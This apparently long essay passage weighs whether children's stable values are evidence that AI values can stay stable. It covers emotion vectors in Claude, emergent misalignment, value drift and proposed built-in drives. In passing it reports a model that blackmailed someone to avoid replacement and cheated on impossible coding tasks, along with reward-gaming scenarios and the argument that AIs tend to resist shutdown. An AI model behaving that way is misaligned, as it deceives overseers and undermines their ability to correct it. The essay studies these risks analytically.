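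This explains why current models do well, but it doesn't show that they would fail elsewhere. On this account, the training text can also do the job of innate feelings wherever people have already written down how they feel. The remaining disagreement is about cases unlike anything people have discussed, which are hard to test because an experimenter has to think of the case and describe it first.

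Millidge doubted that humans do well in those cases either. An ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove of modern morality because we don't worship Ra. Perhaps the Egyptian would agree with us after enough thought, but we are biased towards believing that.

Byrnes went further in his direct reply than in the footnote, saying that he might have been missing something about the illusion and thinking about it wrongly, and that he might write a follow-up. He considers today's language models "basically fine", mainly because they imitate people. He worries about later systems because he expects a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all. Even if imitation remains part of training, he expects reinforcement learning to have more and more influence, and competition to favour AIs that are determined and willing to bend rules.

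Another commenter guessed that, after a day's thought, Byrnes's moral judgements would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. But the commenter expected that after a very long period of reflection, most people would end up closer to Byrnes than the model would, because humans largely share the same innate signals, and gave this only a 70% chance. Nobody has tested either prediction, but if both are right, training text can replace innate feelings in short-term judgements but perhaps not in working out what one's values ultimately imply.

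*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues instead that safety depends mostly on an AI refusing harmful options when they arise. An AI could do this without sharing people's idea of a good future or having especially human motives. This lowers the standard for learned concepts, but the AI would still have to recognise harmful options in unfamiliar circumstances, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

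### Emotion vectors in Claude

If a model consults something like intuitions, researchers may be able to find them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). They had the model write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and recorded its *activations*, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

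The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its emotional words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test that changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user claimed to have taken. As the dose approached dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

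To see whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

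The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read some of the options. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those options by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. In other tests, steering with "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed someone to avoid being replaced 22% of the time without steering, and steering with "desperate" raised that rate.

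So the vectors influence what the model does, as emotions do in people, but that doesn't make them signals in the sense the objection requires. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model trained on human writing could learn how fear, anger and shame relate to one another without having emotions of its own. Steering would work whether or not the model had emotions, because it uses these concepts to predict text. Better evidence would be a state that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts don't fully explain.

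The evidence on this point is mixed. The "desperate" vector rises each time Claude fails at a programming task and falls once its code passes the tests, so it follows the model's own situation. But a character in a novel would also grow more desperate with each failure, and the same vectors become active for fictional characters and for users. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that holds the emotional state of the Assistant, the character that developers train the model to play. The model might instead keep track of such a state by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

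In Byrnes's terms, the vectors most resemble the outputs of learned predictors, since they respond to concepts and affect decisions. In a person, though, the steering system keeps correcting the predictors, and the resulting reward changes what she wants next time. A deployed model's weights stay the same however active the "desperate" vector becomes, and in ordinary training the reward comes from outside the model.

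Anthropic reports that the model acquires the vectors in pretraining and that later training changes when they become active. In Sonnet 4.5, later training made "broody" and "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. On Barrett's theory of emotion, human feelings also depend on learned concepts, but the brain applies those concepts to signals from the body. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us about emotion in brains.

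### Emergent misalignment

Further training might damage a model's values if nothing inside the model corrects them. Betley and colleagues showed that such damage can happen. They fine-tuned models on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in response to unrelated questions as well. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

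*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a version of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Before fine-tuning, none of the model's scored answers were misaligned. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, 40.7% were, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

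The researchers had already found a pattern of activations for honesty in the original model. Adding it to the fine-tuned model raised honesty to between 75% and 79%, higher than before the damage, and cut the misaligned rate by about half, to between 21% and 24%. The fine-tuned model had apparently kept its concept of honesty, but the concept no longer had enough influence. This is a little like the finding that offenders with psychopathy can identify moral violations about as well as other offenders, though the causes are presumably very different.

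Millidge thinks training a model on bad financial advice can affect its other behavior because models have a general concept of evil that connects insecure code, false medical advice and praise for Hitler. He thinks only one or a few directions in a model's activations control this concept, so a push along one of them changes everything connected to it. He hopes the same structure could produce "emergent alignment", where training a model to be good in many respects makes it good in others.

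*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for a shared direction. Fine-tuning changed the model's activations in similar ways for the training examples and the test questions. The activations before fine-tuning also helped to predict how aligned the later answers to particular questions would be, so the pattern of damage depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. The researchers tried different training schedules to see if the model could learn the narrow task equally well with less general harm, but found no strong examples of this.

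Human concern for others seems to depend less on any one source, since people who have never felt pain can still care about others. A child who picks up one bad habit also still feels bad when she hurts a friend, whereas nothing in the fine-tuned model counteracts the new examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because fine-tuning directly changes the machinery that produces every answer, and no ordinary experience does that to a child.

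### Drift under ordinary training

Most further training has a harmless purpose. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) taught mathematics or programming to four small models that developers had already trained to behave well. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept shutdown. The new training did not reward any of these, so the experiment resembles the rat experiment proposed earlier, in which researchers remove a signal after the animals have learned to help.

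With supervised fine-tuning, scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and the largest change was a fall of 26 points. Of 60 comparisons, 18 showed a clear shift, 32 were statistically equivalent to the starting point (within a margin of five points), and the rest were uncertain. Scores got worse in 30 comparisons and better in 28. The models' values mostly stayed near where they started without a signal to maintain them.

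Reinforcement learning with automatic checks did less damage. The average movement was 1.53 points, and only three comparisons showed a clear shift. Byrnes worries most about this kind of training, but the result doesn't contradict him, because the models were small, their training was fairly limited, and a program could verify the answers to the mathematics and programming tasks. Elcock and colleagues cite evidence that flawed rewards can produce deception and broader misalignment.

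They also added the penalty for straying to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models. Average drift fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 3.80 at β = 0.1 and 2.29 at β = 0.5. The penalty reduced improvements as well as harm, as the formula implies.

Changes in the models' behaviour did not always match the changes inside them. A model's tendency to agree with whatever the user said could shift early in fine-tuning and later return part of the way, even though its internal representations kept moving away from their starting point. Two models, or one model at two times, can therefore score alike on a test of values but produce their answers through different internal processes.

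Learned values can evidently last for a while without the signal that taught them. But the experiment barely tests whether they survive ontological change, because a model can learn to solve equations without changing its concept of a person. A fair test would require the model to rebuild the concepts it relied on when it learned to be honest or kind.

### A system that goes on learning

Byrnes expects advanced AI to keep learning after its release, as people do. That learning could change the AI's values, so they would no longer be stable by default, as they are in a model that is fixed at release.

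In his picture of the brain, separate processes update beliefs and desires, but in a language model the same weights hold both. *VISA* (2026) calls the resulting problem "value drift". When researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset meant to teach it knowledge, its measured values also shifted sharply, apparently because it absorbed biases in the data along with the facts. A model that keeps learning this way could damage its values just by keeping its knowledge up to date.

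Engineers have partial remedies. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) investigates which training examples cause the most drift, so that developers can choose examples more carefully. This selection requires 51% more computation. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that store a record of earlier preferences and use it during later training. These methods work somewhat like an external steering system, but people have to build and maintain them.

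A system that understood its own training might also protect its values deliberately. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he thinks an AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. Beren Millidge, in his essay on obedience and alignment, sees something like this in a study of Claude Opus. He thinks Anthropic had instilled values so deeply that the model would fight to protect them, which he considers an impressive success as long as obedience isn't the goal.

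Self-protection preserves bad values as effectively as good ones. Byrnes points out that the values an AI protects may depend on what it happened to learn first, or even on the random numbers used to start its training. An innate drive can correct a child's early mistakes about whom to care for, but an AI that refuses to let its values change would also keep its mistakes.

The survey concludes that developers of continual learners must repeatedly decide which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply in each context. Stored preferences can help only if the system can still interpret them. If it later reorganised its ideas about people, someone would have to translate those preferences into its new concepts. De Blanc tried to solve this problem with his map φ.

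## How far the difference weakens the argument from children

Suppose that the objection's first three premises are all true. Children have fixed signals, those signals keep their values steady, and AI systems have no counterpart. Whether the continuity of children's values then tells us little about AI, as premise 4 claims, depends on what one hoped to learn from it. People use the developmental existence proof to support at least three claims:

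- *Possibility*: some learner can keep its values through ontological change.
- *Tendency*: learners in general tend to keep their values through ontological change.
- *Blueprint*: the human case shows how to build a learner that keeps its values.

### What the objection does to each claim

Children still show that a learner can keep its values while its concepts change. One child who still cares about her friend after rebuilding her idea of sadness is enough to prove this, because she is a learner even if her values depend heavily on signals from her hypothalamus. But an engineer whose system has no fixed signals wants to know whether a learner without them can keep its values. Children have such signals, so they don't prove that it can, though the objection doesn't show that it's impossible.

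The difference weakens the tendency claim most. Anyone who expects an AI to keep its values simply because children keep theirs is assuming that children are representative of learners in general. Children are not representative if they have innate drives that help them keep their values.

The objection changes what a blueprint based on humans must contain, but it doesn't make the blueprint useless. Turner and Pope wanted such a blueprint in 2022 because they were looking for the mechanism that makes people care about things. Byrnes wants one too, although his neuroscience gives the objection much of its support. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AI probably can as well. If humans can't, he adds, we have no hope anyway. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that evolution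 "built a teacher inside the same brain" as the learner, so a designer who copied only the learner would have an incomplete design.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a broader objection, which would make the blueprint very hard to follow. In this account, the values of living things come from their need to maintain themselves by producing their own components, taking in resources and getting rid of waste. An AI's computation is designed to be independent of the physical machine that runs it, so no drive towards self-maintenance affects its decisions. An AI can acquire preferences from people, but it has no inherent values.

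That may be right about where values come from, but the existence proof is about whether they last, and an acquired preference could last a long time. Many of a child's values are acquired too, such as wanting to comfort friends who hide their tears. The paper's remark that an AI's values are "contextually invoked" is more relevant, because a value that depends on the right context might be absent in a situation unlike any in training.

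### Working out the probabilities

A short calculation shows how much the tendency claim loses. Let H be the hypothesis that learners without a fixed signal keep their values through ontological change, and give it a probability of 0.5 before considering the evidence from children. If H is true, suppose that children would certainly keep their values, since learning alone is enough and they also have the signal. If H is false, learning alone is not enough, so let *s* be the probability that the fixed signal alone would keep children's values in place.

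Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of H after we observe that children's values do continue:

P(H | continuity) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*s*) = 1 / (1 + *s*)

The table also shows the results for someone who starts out more doubtful and gives H a probability of 0.2.

| *s* | Probability of H, starting from 0.5 | Probability of H, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
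| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the signal could never have produced continuity by itself, continuity proves H. If it had a 30% chance of doing so, continuity is still fairly good evidence for H. If it had a 90% chance, continuity is hardly any evidence for H, because we would have expected it whether or not H was true.

The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *s*, and H is too simple, because real learners presumably keep some values and lose others. But the calculation shows how two people can agree that children's values continue, and even agree on how plausible H was at the start, yet reach very different conclusions because one thinks *s* is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.9. The evidence from people with unusual signals and the theories of how learned values persist both help to estimate *s*, but together they still allow a wide range.

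However large *s* is, the probability of H never falls below its starting point. The objection can cancel the evidence from children, but it can't turn it into a reason to expect AI values to collapse. Similarly, if a sprinkler was running, wet grass is poor evidence of rain, but it still isn't evidence of a clear sky. Someone who thinks learned values are fragile needs a separate argument, such as Byrnes's about loose concepts like human flourishing.

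*s* may also vary from one value to another. A signal that responds to company and distress could plausibly recreate a general concern for other people each time a child's concepts change. It is less likely to recreate her loyalty to a friend who moved away two years ago, because the friend is no longer there to set it off. If particular loyalties like this survive conceptual change as well as general concern does, that would be better evidence for H. (Parents who keep talking about the friend could also keep the loyalty alive, so a study would have to rule that out.)

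### Why more children don't help

The calculation counts the billions of children who have kept their values as one observation, which would understate the evidence if *s* were a matter of luck in each child. With *s* at 0.9, the chance that ten children would all keep their values through the signal alone would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and seeing all ten keep them would raise the probability of H from 0.5 to about 0.74. A few dozen more such children would bring it close to 1.

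But *s* mostly reflects our uncertainty about how human brains work. If the signal is enough in one child, it is probably enough in nearly all of them, because children inherit much the same circuitry. Observing a second child therefore adds little evidence beyond the first. Learners with different circuitry would be more informative, which is one reason to study AI systems directly.

Pope's side has used a similar point against pessimists. Some pessimists argue from human evolution that an AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow whatever kept it aligned, which they call a "sharp left turn". A commenter on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that evolution can change our expectations about AI only through causes that the two processes share, and that even a shared cause may play a different role in each. One could therefore accept that evolution was bound to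 produce a sharp left turn and still expect none in AI development.

Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to apply it to children as well. For example, a child and a language model both learn by prediction, but if Byrnes is right about the brain, only the language model keeps its beliefs and values in the same weights. Learning by prediction might therefore keep the child's values steady but disturb the model's.

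The continuity of values may also be a product of how people label them. One critic of Turner and Pope argued that human values are not especially stable, and that people identify the stable parts of themselves as their values. For example, a girl's family may call something she cares about a phase if she later stops caring about it, and one of her values if she doesn't. This labelling would make values appear continuous whether or not H is true, so their continuity would not be evidence for H even if *s* were 0.

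This is a fair warning about casual observation, but researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the value before they start observing. The study of birthday presents did something like this by asking children of different ages to perform the same task, but it compared different children instead of following the same ones. A better study would record what a group of three-year-olds cared about, then check every item with the same children three years later.

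### Birds and aircraft

Some critics think the human example is useless to engineers because evolution produced it. One such critic, discussing Turner and Pope's proposal, wrote that animals have empathy and parental instincts because these helped their ancestors, and that AI will not face the same pressures. The critic concluded that relying on empathy in AI was naive.

The reply was that this "proves too much", since it would also show that aircraft, which didn't evolve, can't fly. Evolution explains why birds have wings, but building a wing requires knowing how air flows over it. Similarly, selection may explain why people have empathy, but an engineer needs to know how a brain produces it. Turner and Pope's side added that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles that keep birds in the air also work for machines that lift far more. We can't tell how far human kindness would scale until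 we know what produces it.

The aircraft reply succeeds against the critic, who inferred "AI can't have empathy" from "AI won't evolve". It has less force against premise 3, which is only about AI systems as developers train them today. Birds showed that flight was possible and gave engineers something to study, but that didn't mean an aircraft built without wings would fly. The reply therefore defends the possibility and blueprint claims but doesn't support the tendency claim.

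Even when used to defend the blueprint, the comparison both supports and weakens the case for it. Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of the ends of their wings. Many of his rivals, thinking of ships, imagined steering a level machine with a rudder. Wright had learned from birds what a flying machine had to do, but he and his brother still didn't know how to get the same effect from a man-made wing. By the usual account, the answer came to him while he was idly twisting a cardboard box in their bicycle shop.

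Turner and Pope's side also sees promise in how much people differ. Choosing the kindest person out of 1,000 applies only about ten bits of selection, because halving a group of 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one person. Yet that person may be far kinder than average, which suggests that whatever produces kindness could be improved. But some of the variation probably comes from innate signals, as the twin studies of callous-unemotional traits suggest. If the kindest person in 1,000 has unusually strong sympathy to begin with, she is a good model mainly for designers who can build in sympathy.

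### A crude signal as good news

Another reply accepts nearly all of the objection. Suppose that *s* is high and innate signals do sustain adult values. These signals respond to things such as faces, voices and the taste of sugar. They contain no concept of justice, privacy or a friend's hidden sadness, yet they support values about all three. One researcher, crediting Turner with the insight, concluded that if one simple function of the senses can lead a learner to human values, many others probably could too. Evolution found such a function, which also suggests that it didn't have to be very precise.

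If children need only a crude innate signal, the objection comes close to specifying what engineers would have to build. They would have no chance of copying an elaborate innate guide to every adult concept, but a crude signal sounds much more manageable.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, his response to an essay by Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose, Byrnes agrees that innate drives are simple compared with a large trained network. He guesses that the part relevant to AI safety, which includes compassion, would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (a program written out informally). But he asks why this simplicity should reassure anyone "when we don't know what it is".

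The disagreement is partly about how many crude signals would work. A twenty-digit code is short enough to write on a hand, but there are 10²⁰ such codes, and if only one opens a safe, its shortness doesn't make it easy to guess. If a billion billion of them open it, one guess in a hundred will work on average. The optimists' argument requires that many crude signals would work, but the human case shows only that at least one does. Evidence that evolution found its signals easily would support the optimists, though it is hard to know how many failures came first.

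Byrnes also rejects the idea that developers already have an equivalent of innate drives. Pope and Belrose wrote that "we are the innate reward system" for AIs, and Belrose later said this meant only that developers can directly change a network's circuitry. In case they meant reward models, Byrnes answers that these approximate the preferences of human adults, which are very different from innate drives. For example, a reward model trained on people's judgements of jokes learns an adult sense of humour, which has little to do with the innate laughter circuit he proposes.

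Byrnes accepts that a reward model might still be a good guide to what adults want. But it copies adults' finished values and the concepts that go with them, whereas the crude signal in children is encouraging because it works without either. The success of that signal therefore doesn't show that a reward model will cope with ontological change.

### Did evolution have to tune the drives?

Even crude reward signals might need precise tuning to work. One commenter suggested that human values rest on a delicate balance of short-term rewards, which evolution adjusted against one another over a very long time until people became somewhat cooperative. If so, an engineer who copied only one or two of these drives would not reproduce the balance that makes them work.

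Byrnes's analysis of his own proposed drives gives this some support. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, so it might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. In humans, Approval Reward counteracts this by leading people to take pride in following norms and respecting each other's wishes. Sympathy Reward does nothing if it is too weak and overwhelms the other drives if it is too strong, so Byrnes infers that a workable range probably lies somewhere between, but he doesn't know where.

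Defenders of the human comparison doubt that the balance can be so delicate. The human brain grew quickly over about two million years, which must have changed how it learned from its rewards, and the social world it had to learn about kept changing as other people became cleverer. A finely tuned system should have broken down under these conditions. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that this didn't happen because evolution adapted the brain's protections along with its new mental abilities. The essay presents this as a hopeful precedent, but the explanation also strengthens the tuning objection, because it implies that the drives had to be adjusted repeatedly as brains became more capable.

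More recent history supports the defenders. Genes have had little time to adjust to cities, schools and telephones, yet people who grow up with all three still love their families, so the drives evidently still work after a good deal of change. But they also fail in ways that evolution never had a chance to correct. Critics usually mention contraception and opiates, which are different kinds of failure. Contraception defeats the reproductive purpose of the sex drive without necessarily damaging anything its users care about. Opiate addiction is the better example of a person losing a value, because it can destroy her commitment to her work, friends and children.

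Evolution also corrected mistakes, since people whose drives worked badly left fewer descendants. AI developers can discard bad designs too, and much faster. But they can't rely on this if a fault first becomes apparent in a system powerful enough to stop them from discarding it, and several critics of the human comparison think this is the situation that matters.

If an AI only has to refuse harmful options, as *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues, it may not need a human balance of drives. But the essay acknowledges that an AI which also has long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid.

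### Only among equals

Nearly all the evidence about human values comes from people who live among others of roughly similar power. A child rebuilds her concepts while her parents, teachers and friends can still reward, scold or leave her. As an adult she has more power, but other people can still stop her if she behaves badly enough. They might not be able to stop an advanced AI, and some critics expect that a human who had always been able to destroy any opponent would not turn out kind.

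One critic described how concern for others might develop among people with similar power. A healthy person has a reason to support help for the sick, since she may fall ill herself. If enough people reason this way, they may adopt a general rule that everyone's life has equal worth, and then extend it to people who could never have helped them in return. An AI that could neither fall ill nor lose its position would lack the healthy person's original reason to support such help.

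Parenthood is the natural counterexample. Parents have enormous power over a baby, and most of them use it gently. Many people also love their pets, and some give up meat for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them. So at least some human concern doesn't depend on equal power. But parental care probably has an inherited basis, as the changes in pregnant mice suggest, and most people who love their pets still eat other animals. These cases show that a learner can care about the weak, but not that learners usually do.

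Byrnes says he went back and forth on this problem for a long time, and *Notes on technical alignment* presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that Byrnes stays honest because, when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so the pessimist concludes that it would never imagine being caught and nothing would stop it from lying.

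The optimist replies that fear of exposure can't be the real motive. Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy someone by disagreeing in public if he is sure he's right. He takes pride in being honest, and other people's power over him has little to do with it. People can also try to live up to the standards of a fictional character, who can never find out whether they succeed. The optimist also cites Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew as a ruler who stayed sane and humble through decades of great power, but this example is weaker because Byrnes admits that Lee's power was not absolute.

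Byrnes concludes that some motives can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. This weakens the blueprint claim more than the missing signals do. He warns that human drives have only ever operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI. Even if an engineer copied the drives perfectly, humans would provide no evidence of how they behave in a mind with no equals.

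The calculation can include this doubt. If *s* is 0.3, the evidence from children raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.77. Suppose, though, that H covers only learners among others of similar power. If H is true, there is an even chance that the result also holds for a learner far more powerful than everyone around it, and if H is false, there is no chance that such a learner keeps its values. The probability that it keeps them is then 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.38, compared with 0.25 without the evidence from children.

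Byrnes's pessimist also argues that people tend to start behaving badly when they lose all social contact or gain unchecked power over others. Pride in one's own honesty might last for years by itself but still need occasional real encounters with people who could object. The optimist suggests finding out why those encounters are necessary, in case a designer can change that. The pessimist doubts that anyone can, because a reaction that never needs outside correction may also be unable to adapt to what the learner discovers.

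## What a built-in drive for AI would have to do

An engineer who accepts the objection from innate drives might respond to its third premise, that today's AI systems lack a counterpart to children's drives, by trying to build one. Researchers have proposed several such drives, which differ in what they would respond to and how long they would last.

The evidence from children and animals suggests five requirements by which to judge them:

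- *Fixed rule*: the rule that turns inputs into a signal stays the same when the system's concepts change.
- *Stable inputs*: whatever the rule reads goes on meaning the same thing.
- *Attachment*: the system's learned concepts can come to predict the signal and set it off, as the idea of hidden sadness does in a child.
- *Continued action*: the signal operates for as long as the system learns, including after its release.
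- *A worthwhile target*: a system that becomes very good at getting the signal treats people well as a result.

Salt appetite in rats shows most of these working together. The rule that makes salt attractive to a salt-depleted rat stays the same, the tongue continues to detect salt, the rat can learn to associate a lever with salt, and the drive lasts for the rat's whole life. But a drive this narrow would be undesirable in a powerful AI.

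It is hard to give an AI a built-in drive that has both stable inputs and a worthwhile target. A temperature sensor gives the same reading whatever the AI believes about physics, but people would much rather an AI cared about treating them with respect than about temperature. No sensor detects respect, so the signal would have to come from a learned model, and learned models either change or go out of date.

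### LeCun's intrinsic cost

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022. It sketches an AI with separate modules for perceiving the world, predicting what will happen and choosing actions. Another, the cost module, measures the AI's discomfort as a single number.

In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the AI, by a rule that training can't change. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The AI then chooses actions that it predicts will keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

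This is close to Byrnes's picture of the brain. The intrinsic cost, which LeCun (2022) describes in his slides as containing "hard-wired drives", corresponds to the steering system. The critic acts as a value function. When the AI forms a new concept, the critic can learn what that concept implies for future discomfort, much as the child in case B of the earlier worked example learned to care about real sadness.

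LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the AI's behaviour doesn't collapse or drift in a bad direction. If training could change the intrinsic cost, the AI might learn to find harmful things comfortable, or to feel no discomfort at all. But his design lets another module, the configurator, adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times. This could work like hunger, which rises and falls under a constant rule. If the configurator learns, though, the AI's learning can still affect the drive through it.

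The design includes much less detail about what the AI should find uncomfortable. The main passages on the subject in LeCun's paper, which Byrnes collected in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, are short. A robot might have equivalents of pain (excessive force or heat), hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. It might also enjoy human company and praise, and find people's pain unpleasant. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to program any of the social drives.

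The drives that are easy to program could set an AI against people. Suppose a robot dislikes having a low battery and realises that its owners might not recharge it. It has a reason to charm them or, better still, to arrange a power supply that they can't cut off. This is an example of what AI researchers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay in operation, gather resources and stop others from changing its goals.

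Byrnes considers two replies. The first is that designers could leave out pain, hunger and curiosity, but an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell raises the same problem. The second is that people could treat their AIs well. He answers that sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and being kind to them doesn't make them kind in return.

To see whether the social drives could work, he fills in the missing details. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether somebody nearby is happy and whether somebody is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

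Freezing the network fixes the rule, but the network is reliable only for scenes like those it learned from, and the AI has a motive to look for others. It might discover that films of happy people also produce high scores, start making its own films, and find that certain odd textures raise the scores further. More alarmingly, it might keep people so heavily drugged that they constantly thank it. That would score well for company, joy and praise, and nobody would be in pain. The critic could also make mistakes, because it has to judge plans unlike anything the AI has tried. Byrnes doesn't claim to know which failure would occur, but he thinks something of this kind is likely.

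Another objection to LeCun's design is that the intrinsic cost is fixed but its inputs are learned. They come from the perception module's representation of the world or the world model's predictions. Suppose the perception module describes each scene with 100 numbers, and the 40th is high whenever a person nearby is in pain. Engineers set the intrinsic cost to produce discomfort when that number is high. After another year of learning, the AI represents pain in more detail using the 12th and 77th numbers, and the 40th now measures loud noise. As a result, the AI dislikes noise and is indifferent to people who suffer quietly, even though the intrinsic cost hasn't changed. Engineers can't correct this by adjusting the intrinsic cost, because it is immutable.

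Engineers could avoid this by giving the intrinsic cost its own frozen copy of the perception module. The inputs would keep their meaning but never improve. If the frozen copy couldn't recognise hidden sadness, such sadness would matter to the AI only when the AI expected it to lead to something the copy could recognise, such as tears. If Byrnes is right, the brain's steering system similarly has its own crude senses, but learned predictors also feed back into it, so the thought of a friend's sadness can be unpleasant even if she never cries.

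### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI a more specific drive, something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby, because he knows of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he predicted that any sufficiently smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control (Fortune, 2025), which is the instrumental convergence argument. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he doesn't think people can keep such machines permanently subservient.

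Hinton also addresses whether the drive would last. Palmer, a technology columnist, quotes him as saying that most superintelligent "mothers" wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is reasonable up to a point, since a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop. Unlike LeCun, Hinton relies here on the AI's own wish to keep its drive, so the drive doesn't need to be unchangeable. But an AI could want to keep protecting people and still change its mind about what counts as a person or as protection.

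The proposal met with some mockery. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* called Hinton's vision dystopian and joked about AI agents caring for their "idiot babies", and Palmer found the idea far stranger than Hinton's usual warnings. A more useful criticism is that the proposal names a result, a maternal instinct, but offers no method for engineering it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes doubts that it matters much whether an AI loves humanity, because he thinks companionate love works on much the same engineering principles as Sympathy Reward. Anyone trying to build a loving AI would therefore face the problem that Byrnes has been working on for years.

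A female mouse's response to pups depends partly on the hormones of pregnancy. An AI has no hormones, so designers who wanted to give it a maternal instinct would have to decide what triggers the instinct, how the AI recognises its "babies" and whether the instinct ever fades.

Even a perfect copy of a mother's drive to care for her baby might not be what people want. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it has no say in where the family lives, and she will take away a dangerous toy however much it screams. A mother expects her child to grow up and make its own decisions, but an AI that always saw people as babies might keep them safe in ways they would hate.

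### The *Artificial Id* experiment

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes separating an AI's drive from its reasoning, and borrows Freud's terms for the two parts without adopting his theory. The "id" would determine whether the system continues what it is doing, stops or changes course. The "ego", a language model, would work out how to carry out that choice. The paper, a preprint from September 2026, tests only a very small part of the proposed system.

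In the experiment, a controller with 20 adjustable numbers steers a simulated body around a dish that contains food. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly when the body is near food. When a controller expires, a slightly altered copy of one of the survivors takes over the body. Controllers that keep the body near food last longer and so leave more copies, even though no controller receives a reward or an instruction to find food. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages at a time for 100 lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random starts.

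He tried this in three simulated worlds:

- In the first, a separate guidance force already pushed the body roughly towards the food. Selection favoured controllers that pushed backwards all the time, which kept the body too slow to turn and left it just inside the food region. A controller built by hand to steer with the sensors did better, but selection settled on the trick.
- In the second, the guidance was out of date, so the trick no longer worked. The controllers evolved to steer by a local signal from the food, and spent 68%, 74% and 86% of the time near it in the three runs. The best constant push that ignored the sensors managed about 41%.
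- In the third, the left and right readings of the food sensor swapped halfway through the run. Controllers that could no longer change steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that could still evolve recovered, and did better than the constant push in all three runs.

The sensor swap is the closest such a simple controller can come to an ontological change, because a reading that used to mean "food on the left" now means the opposite. The evolving populations recovered because their lifetimes depended on the body's actual distance from the food, which the swap didn't affect. This rule was fixed, its input kept its meaning, and it continued to operate after the swap, so new behaviour could develop under it. The frozen controllers, like the child in case A, had lost the old connection and couldn't form a new one.

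But a continuing signal wasn't always enough. Shkolnikov also tested populations in which the size of each random change couldn't evolve, and these recovered less reliably. One version stayed near zero in all three runs. A learner must also remain able to change in response to its signal, and he cites evidence that ordinary deep networks can gradually lose this ability under continual training.

In the first world, a lasting drive to be near food produced a trick that its designer hadn't intended, which illustrates the problem of the target. The simulation also makes stable inputs look easier to get than they are, because a program can measure the distance to simulated food exactly, while nobody can measure how well a person's life is going that precisely.

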